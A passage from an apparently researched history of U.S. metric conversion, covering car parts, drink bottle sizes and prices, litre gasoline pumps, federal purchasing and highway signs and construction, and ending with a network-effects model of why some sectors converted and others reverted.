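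Samuel Cabot, a Boston paint company, was too small a buyer to lead the change to metric cans. In 1973 it replaced its quart and gallon cans with one-litre and four-litre cans, after 57 per cent of the salesmen and customers who answered its bulletin favoured the change. Only one manufacturer agreed to make the cans, and only in lots of three railcar loads. They cost 6 to 8 per cent more, and when stocks ran short the next batch could take five weeks to arrive. Cabot went back to quarts and gallons, although its president had wanted metric cans and customers had hardly complained. Caterpillar had a similar difficulty with metric steel bars, which warehouses did not stock. It ordered the smallest quantity the mills would accept and sold some of the steel to its own suppliers. Strang concluded that the largest companies would have to lead, because only they could order enough to make the change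 economical.

### Dual inventories and who paid for them

GM did not convert its old parts, so it had to stock both inch and metric parts for as long as the older cars needed repair. Caterpillar serviced its tractors for about 25 years and might go 10 to 20 years without completely redesigning a model, so Strang estimated that switching to metric bolts would mean stocking both kinds for up to 50 years. The company therefore converted its drawings and steel to metric but kept inch bolts everywhere, including in its foreign plants.

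This brought Caterpillar into conflict with GM, whose Delco division made alternators for Caterpillar's diesel engines. After converting to metric, GM no longer wanted to stock inch bolts, and Caterpillar did not want metric bolts on its assembly lines. One solution they considered was to drill the mounting holes straight through the part, so that a bolt of either kind would fit. Each company had avoided a dual inventory of its own, but their different choices created a need for both kinds of bolt where their products met.

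The costs of conversion were not shared evenly. GAO found that most of the groups affected by the carmakers' decision, including suppliers, dealers, mechanics and unions, saw no need to convert and no benefit in it. Mechanics had to work on cars that mixed metric and inch bolts, and *Hot Rod* magazine was still warning its readers about them in 1985. Caterpillar's machinists normally bought their own measuring instruments, but the company bought a second set, at about $100, for each worker who needed one. Neither of its main unions opposed conversion. GAO expected consumers to eventually pay for conversion, whatever the total cost.

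Hitchcock and Coates were more reassuring, concluding that gradual conversion was not hurting small business, labour or consumers. Their evidence supports this for small manufacturers, most of which had spent little. But they had not set out to study repair shops or car owners, so GAO's account is the better guide to the effects on mechanics.

Shared engineering standards reduced the burden in some places. Ford, Chrysler and GM competed for the same buyers but agreed on metric standards for the equipment used to stamp car parts. USMA reports that suppliers could then keep less stock, and that a carmaker could use components from different suppliers without re-machining them.

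### What stayed in customary units

Conversion took longer than the announcements suggested. In 1978 GAO expected some passenger cars and parts to remain in customary units into the 1990s, and in 1980 Ford's North American vehicles were only 20 per cent metric. By 1988, according to the *Los Angeles Times*, almost all American cars were built to metric measurements. George Baumgartner, Ford's last metric planner, whose job the company had abolished the year before, said that everything was metric except the speedometer and the tyre rims, and that the cost had been negligible.

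Metric bolts are now standard across the American car industry. Wiring began moving to metric standards much later, in the early 2010s according to Jalopnik. That date is hard to reconcile with GM's savings on metric wire decades earlier, unless the change was largely limited to the one division that reported them.

The displays and labels that car owners read have changed least. American speedometers still give miles per hour most prominently, and GM chose to use both systems with the public, so some owners never learned that their cars were metric. Tyre labels mix the two systems. For example, a tyre marked 205/55R16 is 205 millimetres wide and fits a 16-inch rim. Caterpillar, which began its conversion before GM, still uses some inch bolts in its American plants.

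## Wine, soft drinks and gasoline

Carmakers converted the parts that drivers never see and left the speedometer in miles. Sellers of drinks and gasoline could not as easily convert without customers noticing, because customers buy drinks by the bottle and gasoline by the unit on the pump. Between 1975 and 1981, wine and spirits moved entirely to metric bottles, and soft drinks moved partly. Beer and milk stayed in customary sizes, and some gasoline stations tried litres and went back to gallons.

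### Wine and spirits

American winemakers asked for metric bottle sizes because they were worried about imports. In the early 1970s many foreign wines came in bottles slightly smaller than the sizes the Treasury's Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (BATF) allowed American bottlers to use. Some had pushed-up bases that hid the difference from shoppers who did not read the label. In late 1971 the Wine Institute, the trade association of California producers, asked BATF to hold imports to the American sizes. BATF refused. According to *A Study of Metric Conversion of Distilled Spirits Containers* (Simpson, 1981), the bureau thought it inappropriate to impose customary sizes on foreign producers when the National Bureau of Standards had just recommended a national change to metric. Two years later the Institute asked instead for metric sizes that would apply to everyone, and BATF agreed.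 The new sizes became optional on 1 January 1975 and mandatory on 1 January 1979.

Spirits followed wine, partly because many companies sold both. Federal rules allowed ten sizes of spirits bottle but exempted liqueurs and specialities, so shops probably stocked about fifty sizes. The Distilled Spirits Council (DISCUS), a trade association whose members made more than 90 per cent of American sales, petitioned BATF for metric sizes. BATF liked the idea because it could then apply the size rules to imported liqueurs without making foreign producers use American measures. Suppliers could start using the new bottles in October 1976, and the old sizes were no longer legal from 1 January 1980. A Treasury circular to the industry, *Return and Exchange of Distilled Spirits and Wine*, gives the final dates for both drinks and explains that the long phase-in was meant to keep the transition orderly.

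The industry therefore asked for the change, and the government then made it compulsory, so distillers could no longer choose quarts after 1979. The Metric Board had no part in these decisions because BATF made them before the Senate confirmed the Board's members, and BATF had power over bottle sizes that the Board lacked.

Simpson worked for Applied Concepts, a consulting firm that the Metric Board hired to study the spirits conversion. He found that suppliers publicly cited exports, savings from fewer sizes, and fairer competition with undersized imports, but did not say publicly that they also wanted to raise prices and drop unprofitable sizes. Sales of the half-gallon had more than doubled between 1970 and 1975, but suppliers had discounted it to promote their brands and were afraid to raise the price. Several said that a half-gallon cost them more to produce than two quarts. Suppliers'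 average profit margin had fallen from about 4.7 per cent in 1967 to 3.5 per cent in 1974. A slightly smaller bottle at the same price would improve the margin without a visible price increase.

The Distilled Spirits Council of the United States wanted to abolish miniatures and every bottle size above one litre. The airlines, which bought most of the miniatures, blocked their abolition, and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (BATF) blocked the removal of the larger sizes. BATF eventually allowed six sizes, three smaller than the bottles they replaced and three larger.

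| Old bottle | Metric bottle | Change in contents | When suppliers mostly introduced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-pint | 200 ml | −15% | early |
| "Fifth" (four-fifths of a quart) | 750 ml | −1% | early |
| Half-gallon | 1.75 litres | −8% | early |
| Miniature (1.6 fluid ounces) | 50 ml | +6% | late |
| Pint | 500 ml | +6% | late |
| Quart | 1 litre | +6% | late |

BATF had allowed more than three years so that suppliers could wear out their moulds and use up old stock before buying new bottles. But suppliers paid more attention to prices, bringing in the smaller bottles almost as soon as the rules permitted and leaving the larger ones until near the deadline. In the project's final report, which has the same title, Simpson and Barsby (1981) calculated how much suppliers raised the price per unit of volume when each size appeared. The average rise was 5.1 per cent for the smaller bottles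 and 0.5 per cent for the larger ones. The 200-millilitre bottle had the steepest rise, at 12.6 per cent. It held 15 per cent less than the half-pint, so suppliers must on average have charged about 5 per cent less for the bottle, and a customer who did not read the label could have mistaken the increase for a price cut.

### What shoppers paid

GAO published its own study of drinks prices in October 1978, before either conversion was complete. It compared changes in the price per unit of volume between wines and spirits that had moved to metric sizes and those that had not. The unit price of most converted products had risen by up to 11 per cent more than that of the unconverted ones. The largest increases were in the sizes that were hardest to compare. The Metric Maven's *The Singular Beverage Experience*, a blog post about GAO's chapter on drinks, quotes the example of the 4-litre and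 5-litre wine bottles, which are hard to compare with bottles of 750 millilitres, 1.5 litres or 3 litres. GAO concluded that the effect on consumers had been "largely detrimental so far".

The 11 per cent figure is the top of a range, so the typical increase was smaller. GAO also collected its prices in places with some price control, and its results may not hold where shops set prices freely. Distillers introduced the smaller bottles first, so a 1978 study of spirits prices would have captured most of the increases and few of the larger bottles. Simpson and Barsby, who could look back on the whole conversion, put the average increase at the time of the change at 1.6 per cent across all sizes, weighted by volume. Their figure covers only suppliers' prices for spirits, so it does not contradict GAO's, but it is a better guide to what the completed change cost spirits drinkers.

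Even the 1.6 per cent may not all be due to the conversion. Before it, suppliers had avoided higher shelf prices by ageing their spirits for less time and lowering the alcohol content. After allowing for that, Simpson and Barsby estimated that prices rose by 5.3 per cent a year before the conversion and about 4.4 per cent a year during and after it. They could not determine whether the conversion raised prices overall or only affected when suppliers raised them.

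Simpson and Barsby estimated the direct cost at $21 million, which was small for an industry with annual sales of about $3 billion. Suppliers saved about $8.5 million a year by standardising bottles, labels and caps, but the new bottles were smaller on average, so suppliers needed more of them, which cancelled some and perhaps all of the saving.

Few buyers seem to have noticed the details of the change. In the summer of 1981, the Opinion Research Corporation telephoned 2,006 adults, about half of whom bought spirits. Ninety-one per cent of the buyers were satisfied with the available sizes, but at least 78 per cent did not know how much was in any bottle they bought, and at least 63 per cent could not name any of the six legal sizes. Most of them could not have noticed that a bottle had shrunk, so their satisfaction does not show that they had been treated fairly.

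According to USMA's *The United States Metric Board (USMB)*, a history of the Board, the contractors found that stronger government guidance would have served the public interest better. Their reports carried a notice that the Board did not necessarily endorse the contents. Their evidence was that BATF had no plan for finding out what consumers wanted and had relied on a few letters and self-appointed metric groups. No consumer who wrote in had supported the 1.75-litre bottle. Suppliers and bottle makers had told BATF that anything larger would be uneconomical to produce, an argument that Simpson and Barsby judged to be largely a red herring. They thought BATF would probably have chosen a two-litre bottle if it had had good evidence of what consumers preferred.

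Simpson and Barsby expected that, without a regulator, the distillers would still have changed their bottles. But if the Metric Board had opposed them on an important point, such as shrinking the half-gallon, they would have dropped the metric plan and adjusted the customary sizes instead. They would also have risked breaking antitrust law by agreeing on sizes among themselves, whereas the law allowed them to cooperate in petitioning BATF. Stronger guidance from BATF could have protected shoppers because BATF could insist on it. If an adviser without that power had asked for a fairer conversion, the distillers might have abandoned metric sizes.

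GAO suggested that shops display the price per unit of volume. Customers could then compare bottles of any size without a change of units, and producers could keep whatever sizes suited them. GAO thought this might do consumers more good than converting many products to metric sizes.

### Soft drinks, beer and milk

No regulator set a date for soft drinks to convert. After one producer's metric bottles sold well, several other large producers introduced metric sizes in many parts of the country. They usually did so when they were bringing in a new container anyway, which presumably kept the extra cost low. GAO found no industry-wide plan to convert. It thought round metric sizes would make soft drinks easier to compare if the trend continued. Some companies reported that they had not raised prices when they converted, but GAO could not check this.

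Brewers saw only costs in conversion and kept their customary sizes, although some printed metric equivalents on their labels. Dairies printed metric equivalents on most milk containers but saw no benefit in new sizes, because their customary ones were already rational.

Soft-drink companies could convert in part because each could sell a metric bottle regardless of what its rivals did. A shop could put a litre bottle next to a quart, and customers could buy the litre without knowing much about metric units. The producer could also keep its old sizes and drop the new one if it sold badly.

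### Gasoline by the litre

Most gasoline pumps of the 1970s calculated the bill with gears, which multiplied the volume of fuel by a price the station set on a dial. On most pumps the dial had only three digits, so the price could not exceed 99.9 cents a gallon. By April 1979 gasoline already cost more than a dollar a gallon in Chicago and Honolulu. The national average was $1.104 in January 1980 and $1.246 that December, according to American Automobile Association figures in Automotive Fleet's *Gasoline Prices Continued to Rise During 1980* (1981).

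A station could install a new mechanism that accepted prices up to $1.999, or change the gears so that the pump measured litres, since gasoline at a dollar a gallon costs only 26.4 cents a litre. As a stopgap, it could set the dial to half the real price and have the attendant double the total by hand, as stations had done in 1974, when many pumps could not go above 49.9 cents.

The United States Metric Board heard 23 witnesses in Washington on 2 and 3 May 1979. Its report, *The Conversion of Retail Fuel Pump Computers to Sale by the Liter* (1979), put the cost of a new gallon mechanism at about $251 per hose, including fitting. Adapting an existing pump to litres cost between $59 and $72, though the oldest pumps needed a new or rebuilt mechanism in either case. At these prices, switching to litres would have saved $94 million across about 1.1 million hoses.

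| Owner of the pumps | Cost of staying with gallons | Cost of changing to litres | Saving from litres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 major oil companies | $52.8 million | $51.5 million | $1.3 million |
| Regional refiners and the largest distributors | $77.9 million | $42.1 million | $35.8 million |
| Small distributors | $33.0 million | $18.6 million | $14.4 million |
| Dealers who owned their stations | $86.2 million | $43.3 million | $42.9 million |
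| All owners | $249.9 million | $155.4 million | $94.4 million |

Almost all the saving would have gone to the smaller owners. A typical dealer would have paid $866 instead of $1,723. The major companies had little to gain because they had started fitting a new mechanism that could handle both litres and gallon prices above a dollar. Exxon began in late 1978, and Mobil expected to finish by the end of 1981. These estimates depend on the number of pumps. Using the count of about 1.4 million hoses from Shell's survey raised the total saving to $186 million, with most of the increase going to the majors. But a Shell engineer testified that a company replacing its pumps on the normal schedule would hardly notice the extra cost.

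The saving was tiny for drivers. Jack Blum, the lawyer for a group of independent station chains, pointed out that one cent on every gallon came to about $1 billion a year, so the $94 million saving was worth less than a tenth of a cent a gallon for one year. Bruce Ratner, New York City's commissioner of consumer affairs, estimated that rounding litre prices to end in nine-tenths of a cent could cost drivers $120 million to $140 million a year, more than the Board expected to save. He also cited what he called the "metric rip-off" in wine and spirits. The U.S. Office of Consumer Affairs supported litres, but its witness mentioned how unpopular that conversion had been. The distillers' pricing had made it harder to convince people that the next conversion was honest.

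On 21 June 1979 the Board voted 13 to 1 for a resolution urging everyone affected to help plan a voluntary switch to selling gasoline by the litre. According to the resolution, the industry "generally indicates a willingness" to make the change. The hearings had been less encouraging. Chevron would support litres only if a law required them, and was willing to convert second or third but not first. Shell favoured litres but expected its dealers to lose business if their competitors stayed with gallons. The Society of Independent Gasoline Marketers reported that 60 to 65 per cent of the members who answered its questionnaire wanted litre pricing, but it opposed a voluntary change and did not want to go first. The companies also feared that agreeing on a date among themselves might break antitrust law. The Board's staff concluded that a general conversion would probably need either a mandate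 or "coordinating leadership". The Board could not issue a mandate, and few companies were likely to follow its lead without one.

A station that switched to litres on its own had a problem with its price sign. Blum argued that drivers would cross the street to save two cents a gallon but not to save half a cent a litre, though the two savings are about the same. The Board's staff also thought that drivers who saw signs in both units would compare the gallon prices and ignore the litre ones. A litre station could solve this by also posting its price per gallon, but this made litres seem pointless to customers.

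People cared much less about the unit at the pump. In 1974 the oil company Sun tested litre pumps in Philadelphia and Florida, and about 80 per cent of customers favoured the change or did not mind it, although local publicity may have attracted people who were already sympathetic. Amoco found that opponents of litres outnumbered supporters by more than four to one, but also that 90 to 97 per cent of purchases were for a round sum of money or a full tank. Drivers could fill up without knowing what a litre was, but they needed a familiar unit to decide which station to stop at.

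Very few stations switched to litres. The Petroleum Equipment Institute (PEI) says only that "hundreds" did, and that the change failed because the public saw no advantage in it. The American Petroleum Institute had told the Board that there were more than 170,000 service stations in the country, so even a thousand would have been less than 0.6 per cent. Representatives of 35 states who met in Iowa in 1981 reported that the change was going more slowly than expected and that some stations had gone back to gallons. USMA names Standard Oil in California, probably the parent company of Chevron.

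Stations had sold gasoline by the litre mainly because old pumps could not show a gallon price above a dollar, and that reason disappeared as owners replaced the pumps. The manufacturer could make about 400,000 of the new mechanisms a year. If a mechanism had metric gears, the operator could switch between litres and gallons by pulling a lever. Stations that went back to gallons probably had this equipment, since old pumps with litre gears still could not show prices above a dollar. For little more than the cost of changing the displays, these stations could again post a price that drivers could compare with the one across the street.

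Canada handled the same problem by law. Under Justice Canada's *Weights and Measures Regulations*, stations had to sell by the gallon until the end of 1978, could use either unit in 1979 and 1980, and had to sell by the litre from 1981. Canadian companies were no more eager to go first. Sun's dealers there planned to wait as long as possible because customers disliked the metric system. But a station that changed early knew its competitors would have to follow within two years. Owners had been ordering pumps with metric gears since 1975, and about 80 per cent of Canadian pumps had them by early 1979. Most owners paid 30 to 300 Canadian dollars a hose, with no subsidy. The government gave small stations in remote areas more time. Nicholas Murray of the Consumers Association of Canada told the Board that even two years was too long. He also expected Americans to object more strongly than Canadians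 had, because Americans trusted the oil companies less.

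## Federal purchasing and highway construction, 1988 to 2008

In August 1988 the U.S. Congress set a deadline for metric use, as Canada had done for its gasoline stations, but only for the federal government. The Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act made metric units the "preferred system of weights and measures" for American trade and commerce. It required every federal agency to use them in its purchasing, grants and other business by the end of September 1992, as far as this was economically feasible. Congress reasoned that world trade was increasingly metric and that American firms were often at a disadvantage because they used different units. People could still use customary units outside business.

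The Metric Board could only advise. The new law relied on federal spending, since suppliers might convert to win contracts and states might convert to get grants. The government turned out to have very little influence through its purchases and a good deal through its highway grants.

### Plans without metric products

Agencies started slowly. According to GAO's *Metric Conversion* (1990), only 6 of the 37 agencies it surveyed had finished the guidelines the law required, and more than three-quarters of the conversion work remained. Officials considered conversion inevitable but gave it few resources, much as large companies had done in the 1970s.

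In July 1991 President George H. W. Bush signed Executive Order 12770, which put the Department of Commerce in charge of the federal effort. Each agency had to write a transition plan by the end of November 1991 and report on its progress and problems by June 1992. The order did get agencies to plan. Only one had a transition plan in 1990, but more than 30 had one by the time GAO's *Metric Conversion* (1994) examined how agencies were carrying out their plans. The Department of Education, which led the committee meant to teach the public about metric units, was among the laggards and still had only a draft.

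The plans did little to change what agencies could buy. The General Services Administration buys everyday supplies for other agencies, and its supply service compared its purchases with total sales in 15 product groups, including soap, paint, washing machines and paper. In ten of them it bought less than 1 per cent of the total. Its largest share was 5.9 per cent, for office chairs and for filing cabinets. For most of these suppliers, the federal government was too small a customer to make switching to metric worthwhile.

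The supply service surveyed 68 suppliers and received replies from 46 companies and trade associations. Few offered metric products, though half were willing to restate existing sizes in metric units. The service therefore settled for soft conversion and rewrote each specification when it came up for its usual five-year review. The Defense Department had the same difficulty with food, on which it spent $7.6 billion a year, slightly more than 1 per cent of the national total. In its industry survey, 99 per cent of replies did not support going further with metric units.

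Other purchasing rules made the metric one harder to follow. Agencies had to buy ordinary commercial products wherever these would do, and most of those were in customary sizes. They also had to favour American goods, while metric products were easier to find abroad. GAO found no agency that had decided how much extra it would pay for a metric product. The Government Printing Office sought bids to print two tax publications, with runs of 800,000 and 1.6 million copies, on A4 paper, the international standard size. The bids were over 30 per cent higher than the cost of printing on American letter paper, and the office cancelled the job. The presses could fit only one of the longer A4 pages in the space that held two letter pages, so printers would have had to discard a lot of paper.

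### Ships, satellites and buildings

The government's influence was limited even over warships and spacecraft, which it orders to its own designs, because their builders depend on parts that suppliers already make and often on earlier designs. The Defense Department's policy was to keep a weapon in its original units throughout its service unless conversion offered an advantage. NASA ruled out converting the space shuttle and thought that converting its planned space station would be impractical and costly.

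New projects could also get a waiver. By the time of GAO's review, the Defense Department had granted two, for an oceanographic research ship and a submarine combat system, and NASA had granted four. NASA excused two science programmes mainly because they reused older designs or hardware, and a third to save time and money. The fourth waiver let the builders of a satellite for measuring tropical rainfall use mixed units.

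The Navy asked for a waiver for a new class of assault ships that would replace 41 older vessels, but withdrew the request in November 1992 after metric officials objected. It agreed to design the hull, deck layout and structure in metric units, and to use metric equipment where cost and schedule allowed. GAO recommended this approach, in which agencies convert the parts of a system that they can and leave the rest. Caterpillar had made a similar compromise when it bought metric steel but kept inch bolts.

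The Defense Department's lists of metric weapons overstated progress. They included 65 systems in production with metric components, but the department's metric coordinator had seen estimates that several were only about 5 per cent metric. His best example of metric conversion was the Comanche, a light helicopter with an engine that mechanics could overhaul using 6 tools instead of 40, but by then the government had cut the programme back to three prototypes.

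GSA suggested to GAO that someone should reassess whether the legal requirement was workable before agencies spent more on it. GAO disagreed because agencies had already made progress in preparing, but accepted that the government could not succeed as "a metric island in a nonmetric nation".

Federal building projects were the main exception. Agencies spent about $40 billion a year on construction and had agreed to design all new facilities in metric units by January 1994. By July 1993, metric projects worth about $12 billion were being planned, designed or built. The change was easy because about 95 per cent of building products would stay the same size, with only the numbers on drawings and labels changing. A GSA project manager said that at least three respected American suppliers could provide each product that did change size, at little or no extra cost.

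Agencies also had more control here because they wrote the specifications themselves instead of choosing from a catalogue. Some years later, the engineer and columnist Jim Thorne, in *Are we going metric now or later?*, described federal building as predominantly metric. This was a success by the law's standards, but almost all of it was soft conversion, which did little to change what manufacturers made.

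Federal research grants also required metric units, which scientists already used. Elsewhere, according to GAO, resistance grew the more directly a change affected firms or the public. The National Weather Service had calculated in metric units for decades, but still converted its results for television and radio stations, which feared losing their audiences. The Secretary of Agriculture exempted every programme that dealt directly with farmers. When the Interior Department asked oil and gas companies and their associations about metric records, 72 of the 74 that replied opposed them.

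### Road signs

The Federal Highway Administration, which distributes federal money for roads, already knew how the public might react. States had put up metric signs on their own initiative in the early 1970s. Ohio began in 1973, and 13 states had some by the time Congress passed the 1975 Act, according to Gribblenation's *America's Various Flirtations with the Metric System* (2026), a history on a website about roads. In April 1977 the agency announced that every speed limit sign in the country would be metric by the end of September 1978.

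The agency had not decided what the signs would say. The national limit of 55 miles per hour equalled 88.5 kilometres per hour, and the choice was between 88 and 90. Ninety was easier to remember but exceeded the limit Congress had set in 1974, so Congress would have had to change the law. In June the agency's head, William Cox, dropped the whole plan. He said more than 5,000 people had sent comments, about 98 per cent of them negative. Time's *Getting the U.S. to Measure Up* puts the number of protest letters at nearly 5,000. In its 1978 report, GAO cited the "aborted" sign plan as a federal attempt to convert people who had shown neither the desire nor the readiness to change. Congress barred the use of federal money for metric signs in 1978 and did not lift the ban until 1991, according to USMA.

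Two states tried metric road signs on a small scale. In 1979 Arizona put up kilometre signs on Interstate 19, a 63-mile highway from Tucson to the Mexican border, as a trial for a possible wider change. Legal complications kept the speed limits in miles per hour, but most of the highway still has metric distance signs. Florida passed a law in 1983 that added kilometres per hour to new speed limit signs for foreign tourists, but abandoned the scheme in 1987 when the maximum speed limit rose.

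After Congress lifted the ban in 1991, the highway agency tried again with a plan to put metric signs on all roads by 30 September 1996. In August 1993 it asked the public to comment on three options: replacing signs over four to seven years as they wore out, changing them all within six months to a year, or putting up signs in both units first. GAO's *Highway Signs* (1995) reports that 2,288 of the 2,731 people and organisations that replied opposed any conversion. Most objected to the cost, and a majority thought the money would be better spent on repairing roads and bridges. About 70 per cent of the other 443 preferred the quick change.

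Nobody had worked out the national cost of converting road signs, so GAO made two rough estimates. Canada had changed about 241,000 signs in two months in 1977, at $55.70 each in 1995 American dollars. Alabama, one of the few states preparing to convert, expected to pay about $70 per sign. For the 6 million signs the highway agency guessed the country had, the total would be $334 million at Canada's cost or $420 million at Alabama's. Neither total includes the cost of teaching drivers what the new numbers meant.

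Even the higher estimate was only about 2 per cent of the $18 billion that the federal government gave the states for highways each year. But Congress had forbidden the states to use that money for metric signs in 1994 and 1995, and Virginia barred the use of state money as well. About 70 per cent of the road mileage was local, so counties and towns would have had to pay for much of the work, and some of them probably had no record of how many signs they owned. In June 1994 the highway agency put off sign conversion until after 1996.

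Canadian officials had called their country's change to metric road signs the biggest "non-event" in recent history. *Metric Highways Revisited* (Lindly and Turner, 1994) attributes the smooth change to careful planning and publicity, including newspaper advertisements, broadcasts and displays of the new signs. Canada was also converting the rest of the country at the time, so its drivers had other reasons to learn metric units, whereas American drivers would have encountered kilometres mainly on the road.

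Alabama continued converting for a while without a federal requirement. By the end of 1995 it had put up 36,724 kilometre posts and was installing speed limit signs in kilometres per hour. Each sign also showed the limit in miles per hour on a sticker that workers could peel off when the rest of the country converted. After public complaints, the state removed the posts by early 1998.

### The 1996 deadline for construction

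The highway agency kept to its timetable for converting construction plans, which drivers do not see. Any contract for federally aided construction that a state advertised after 30 September 1996 had to use only metric units. A state could refuse this condition of federal aid, but none was likely to give up its share of $18 billion a year. The agency would allow exceptions only for individual projects, and only in states that had made a conscientious effort to convert.

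State highway departments write the specifications that contractors build to, so they had to convert their design manuals, standard drawings and computer programs. Some dimensions also changed slightly. Lanes 12 feet wide became 3.6 metres, about 6 centimetres narrower. But road-building methods stayed the same, and most of the difficulties concerned materials.

The reasons for converting were weaker than the incentive. Lindly and Turner, civil engineers at the University of Alabama, listed international trade, simpler calculations and the federal mandate itself as reasons to convert. The trade argument is hard to apply to roads, which are not exported. The highway agency answered that American firms sell engineering skills and equipment abroad. GAO noted that AASHTO, the association of state highway officials, thought it difficult to show that the industry would benefit substantially. Many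 states were therefore converting chiefly because Washington required it, so the effort was vulnerable if Congress changed its mind.

In November 1995, the *National Highway System Designation Act of 1995*, in a section headed "Relief from mandates", indefinitely barred the Secretary of Transportation from requiring metric signs. It also barred him from requiring metric plans or contracts before 30 September 2000, in effect postponing the deadline for construction by four years.

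Most states continued anyway. Jennifer Balis, in *The Metric Conversion Status for the Highway Program*, explains that a project takes an average of three years from concept to contract. The postponement came ten months before the old deadline, too late for most states to change their timetables without causing more confusion. In 1997 the agency recognised 42 state departments as having "substantially completed" conversion. These departments had converted all or nearly all of their key drawings, specifications and manuals, were developing all new projects in metric units, and were working with contractors and local governments on the change.

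Metric projects made up 45 per cent of the highway construction programme by value in 1997 and just under 65 per cent in 1998. The states expected the share to reach 85 per cent in 1999, though Thorne gives a forecast of 75 per cent.

States reported spending about $73 million on conversion between 1992 and 1997, or about 6 cents for every $100 of the $118 billion the federal government authorised for highway construction in that period. The median state spent about $1 million. Several states had not tracked their costs, and the total leaves out what contractors spent. Balis, an engineer at the highway agency, reported few bidding errors and no major problems, and said that designers and contractors preferred metric units once they had used them. She was urging the states to finish converting, so her account probably favours the change. She acknowledged that small and medium-sized contractors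 were still worried about the cost, which the agency was only then paying someone to study.

### The return to customary units

In June 1998 Congress passed the Transportation Equity Act for the 21st Century, which deleted the words "Before September 30, 2000" from the 1995 highway law. This made the temporary ban on requiring metric construction permanent, so each state could choose its own units.

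Several states told the highway agency that they would not go back to customary units, whatever Congress did. Others expected state politics to force them back despite the time and expense. Balis warned of a "hodgepodge" in which contractors, consultants and suppliers working in several states would have to use both systems. A year later, the Federal Highway Administration was still trying to keep the states on one system. Its rule on traffic signs and markings, *National Standards for Traffic Control Devices; Metric Conversion* (1999), reported that most of the federal-aid programme was being built in metric units and that full conversion remained the agency's goal.

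The agency could now only encourage metric use, and states began returning to customary units. New Jersey Department of Transportation's *Converting Metric to English Standards*, a March 2001 notice to staff, cites an AASHTO survey showing that the number of states using customary units or returning to them rose from 3 in 1998 to 31 by the end of 2000. Thorne reports that 16 states remained metric-only and 7 used both systems, and that these 23 accounted for about half of federal highway spending. That would leave 27 states using customary units, which suggests that he was writing in about 2000.

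New Jersey changed back to customary units mainly for compatibility, rather than on the merits of either system. Its department was the only transport agency in the state that used metric units, and it had built more than 98 per cent of its existing highways in customary units. The construction industry, county and municipal engineers and the other transport agencies all wanted it to change back. The department also cited the national trend, so other states' earlier reversals made its own easier. A bridge builder who had learned to work in metric units for several state customers had less reason to keep doing so each time one of them changed back.

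California kept metric units longer, having adopted them in 1993 to comply with federal law. Felker (2002), in *Reaffirmation of Metric Policy*, told the state's highway staff to use only metric units, with no dual units in plans or manuals. The exceptions included road signs and work that railways had to review. In July 2004, the department's director decided to return to customary units, and Leonardo (2004) explained the decision to staff in *Metric to U.S. Customary Units (English) Transition*. A team had considered five options, which included keeping the all-metric policy, using dual units in various ways, and returning completely to customary units. It chose a complete return because contractors, local agencies in California, other state highway departments and the public all used customary units.

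The team also expected changing back to save money. Leonardo predicted that annual savings would outweigh the initial cost, mainly because contractors would submit lower bids. He gave no figures, so it is hard to know how much the metric policy had added to the price of roads. The prediction is plausible if contractors charged extra for working in units that none of their other customers used.

Returning to customary units took years, as converting to metric had. Leonardo told staff not to start projects in customary units until the department had rewritten its manuals, standard plans and software, then allowed two more years for projects already in progress. *Metric to U.S. Customary (English) Units Transition Plan* (Land, 2005) set out the next steps in February 2005, and the change began in March.

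In November 2008 the highway agency's executive director, Jeffrey Paniati, ended its own commitment to metric units. Paniati (2008) wrote in *Update on Metric Use Requirements for FHWA Documents* that all the state departments had gone back to using only inches and pounds. This was true of their policies but not yet of all their work. In July 2009 Caltrans, the California department, still had 91 metric projects that it had not advertised to contractors.

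Paniati also wrote that the momentum of the highway programme "came to an end in 1995", when Congress took away the agency's power to require conversion. This does not match the agency's figures, which show the metric share of construction rising by about 20 percentage points between 1997 and 1998. Some of that rise reflects earlier decisions, because projects contracted in 1998 had usually entered design in about 1995. But the projects that states expected to build in 1999 would have entered design in about 1996, after the law had passed, and a still larger share of those were metric. States had also been told only that the requirement was postponed until 2000, so a department that stopped converting in 1996 risked having to start again. The large-scale return to customary units began after June 1998, when Congress dropped the 2000 requirement.

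The 1988 law still applied to the highway agency, which had kept using metric units in its daily work for ten years after the states became free to stop. Paniati invoked the law's exemption for cases where metric use was impractical, on the grounds that all the agency's partners had stopped using metric units. Each office could choose its own units. Offices that wanted to show both were to put the customary figure first and the metric one in brackets, the reverse of the agency's earlier practice.

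## Why some sectors converted and others went back

State highway departments converted to metric units while federal grants depended on it, and went back after Congress removed the condition. Carmakers converted without any such condition and stayed metric. Both outcomes fit a theory economists developed in the 1980s about how users move from one standard to another. Other explanations also have some merit, including the quality of the old inch standards, the lack of compulsion, the politics of the period and the size of the American market.

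### Ten firms and a better standard

*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) showed that the network benefit of a shared standard can hold back a better one. If users have to move gradually, the early ones suffer most from being incompatible with everyone else, so each may wait for the others and nobody moves. Farrell and Saloner call this excess inertia. They call the opposite problem excess momentum. Once enough users have moved, the rest have fewer and fewer compatible partners, and they may switch too, even if the change makes the group as a whole worse off.

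An invented example shows both effects. Ten firms all trade with one another in customary units. Each gains 3 for every other firm on the same system, so each starts with 9 × 3 = 27. Converting to metric costs a firm 12 but also brings it an extra 15 whatever the others do, perhaps because it no longer must redraw its designs for a foreign factory.

If all ten firms convert, each ends with 27 + 15 − 12 = 30, which is 3 more than before. But a firm that counts only the *k* partners that have already converted expects 3(9 − *k*) from staying with customary units and 3*k* + 15 − 12 from converting.

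| Other firms already on metric units | Result of staying | Result of converting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 3 |
| 2 | 21 | 9 |
| 4 | 15 | 15 |
| 5 | 12 | 18 |
| 9 | 0 | 30 |

The first firm to convert would reduce its payoff from 27 to 3. When four others have converted, the two choices have equal payoffs, so no firm has a reason to convert until five others have. After that, each conversion makes the next more attractive, and the last firm on customary units would have a payoff of zero.

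A large buyer can carry the group past this point. If it converts and brings four suppliers with it, the other five firms all gain by following. Until they do, each of the first five gets only 15. The buyer therefore needs its own reason to convert first, and the suppliers must fear losing the buyer more than they fear the low payoff in the meantime.

Paying firms to convert one at a time is much harder. The first firm would need more than 24 to make up its loss, the second more than 18, the third more than 12 and the fourth more than 6. The payments total at least 60, twice what all ten firms together would gain from converting.

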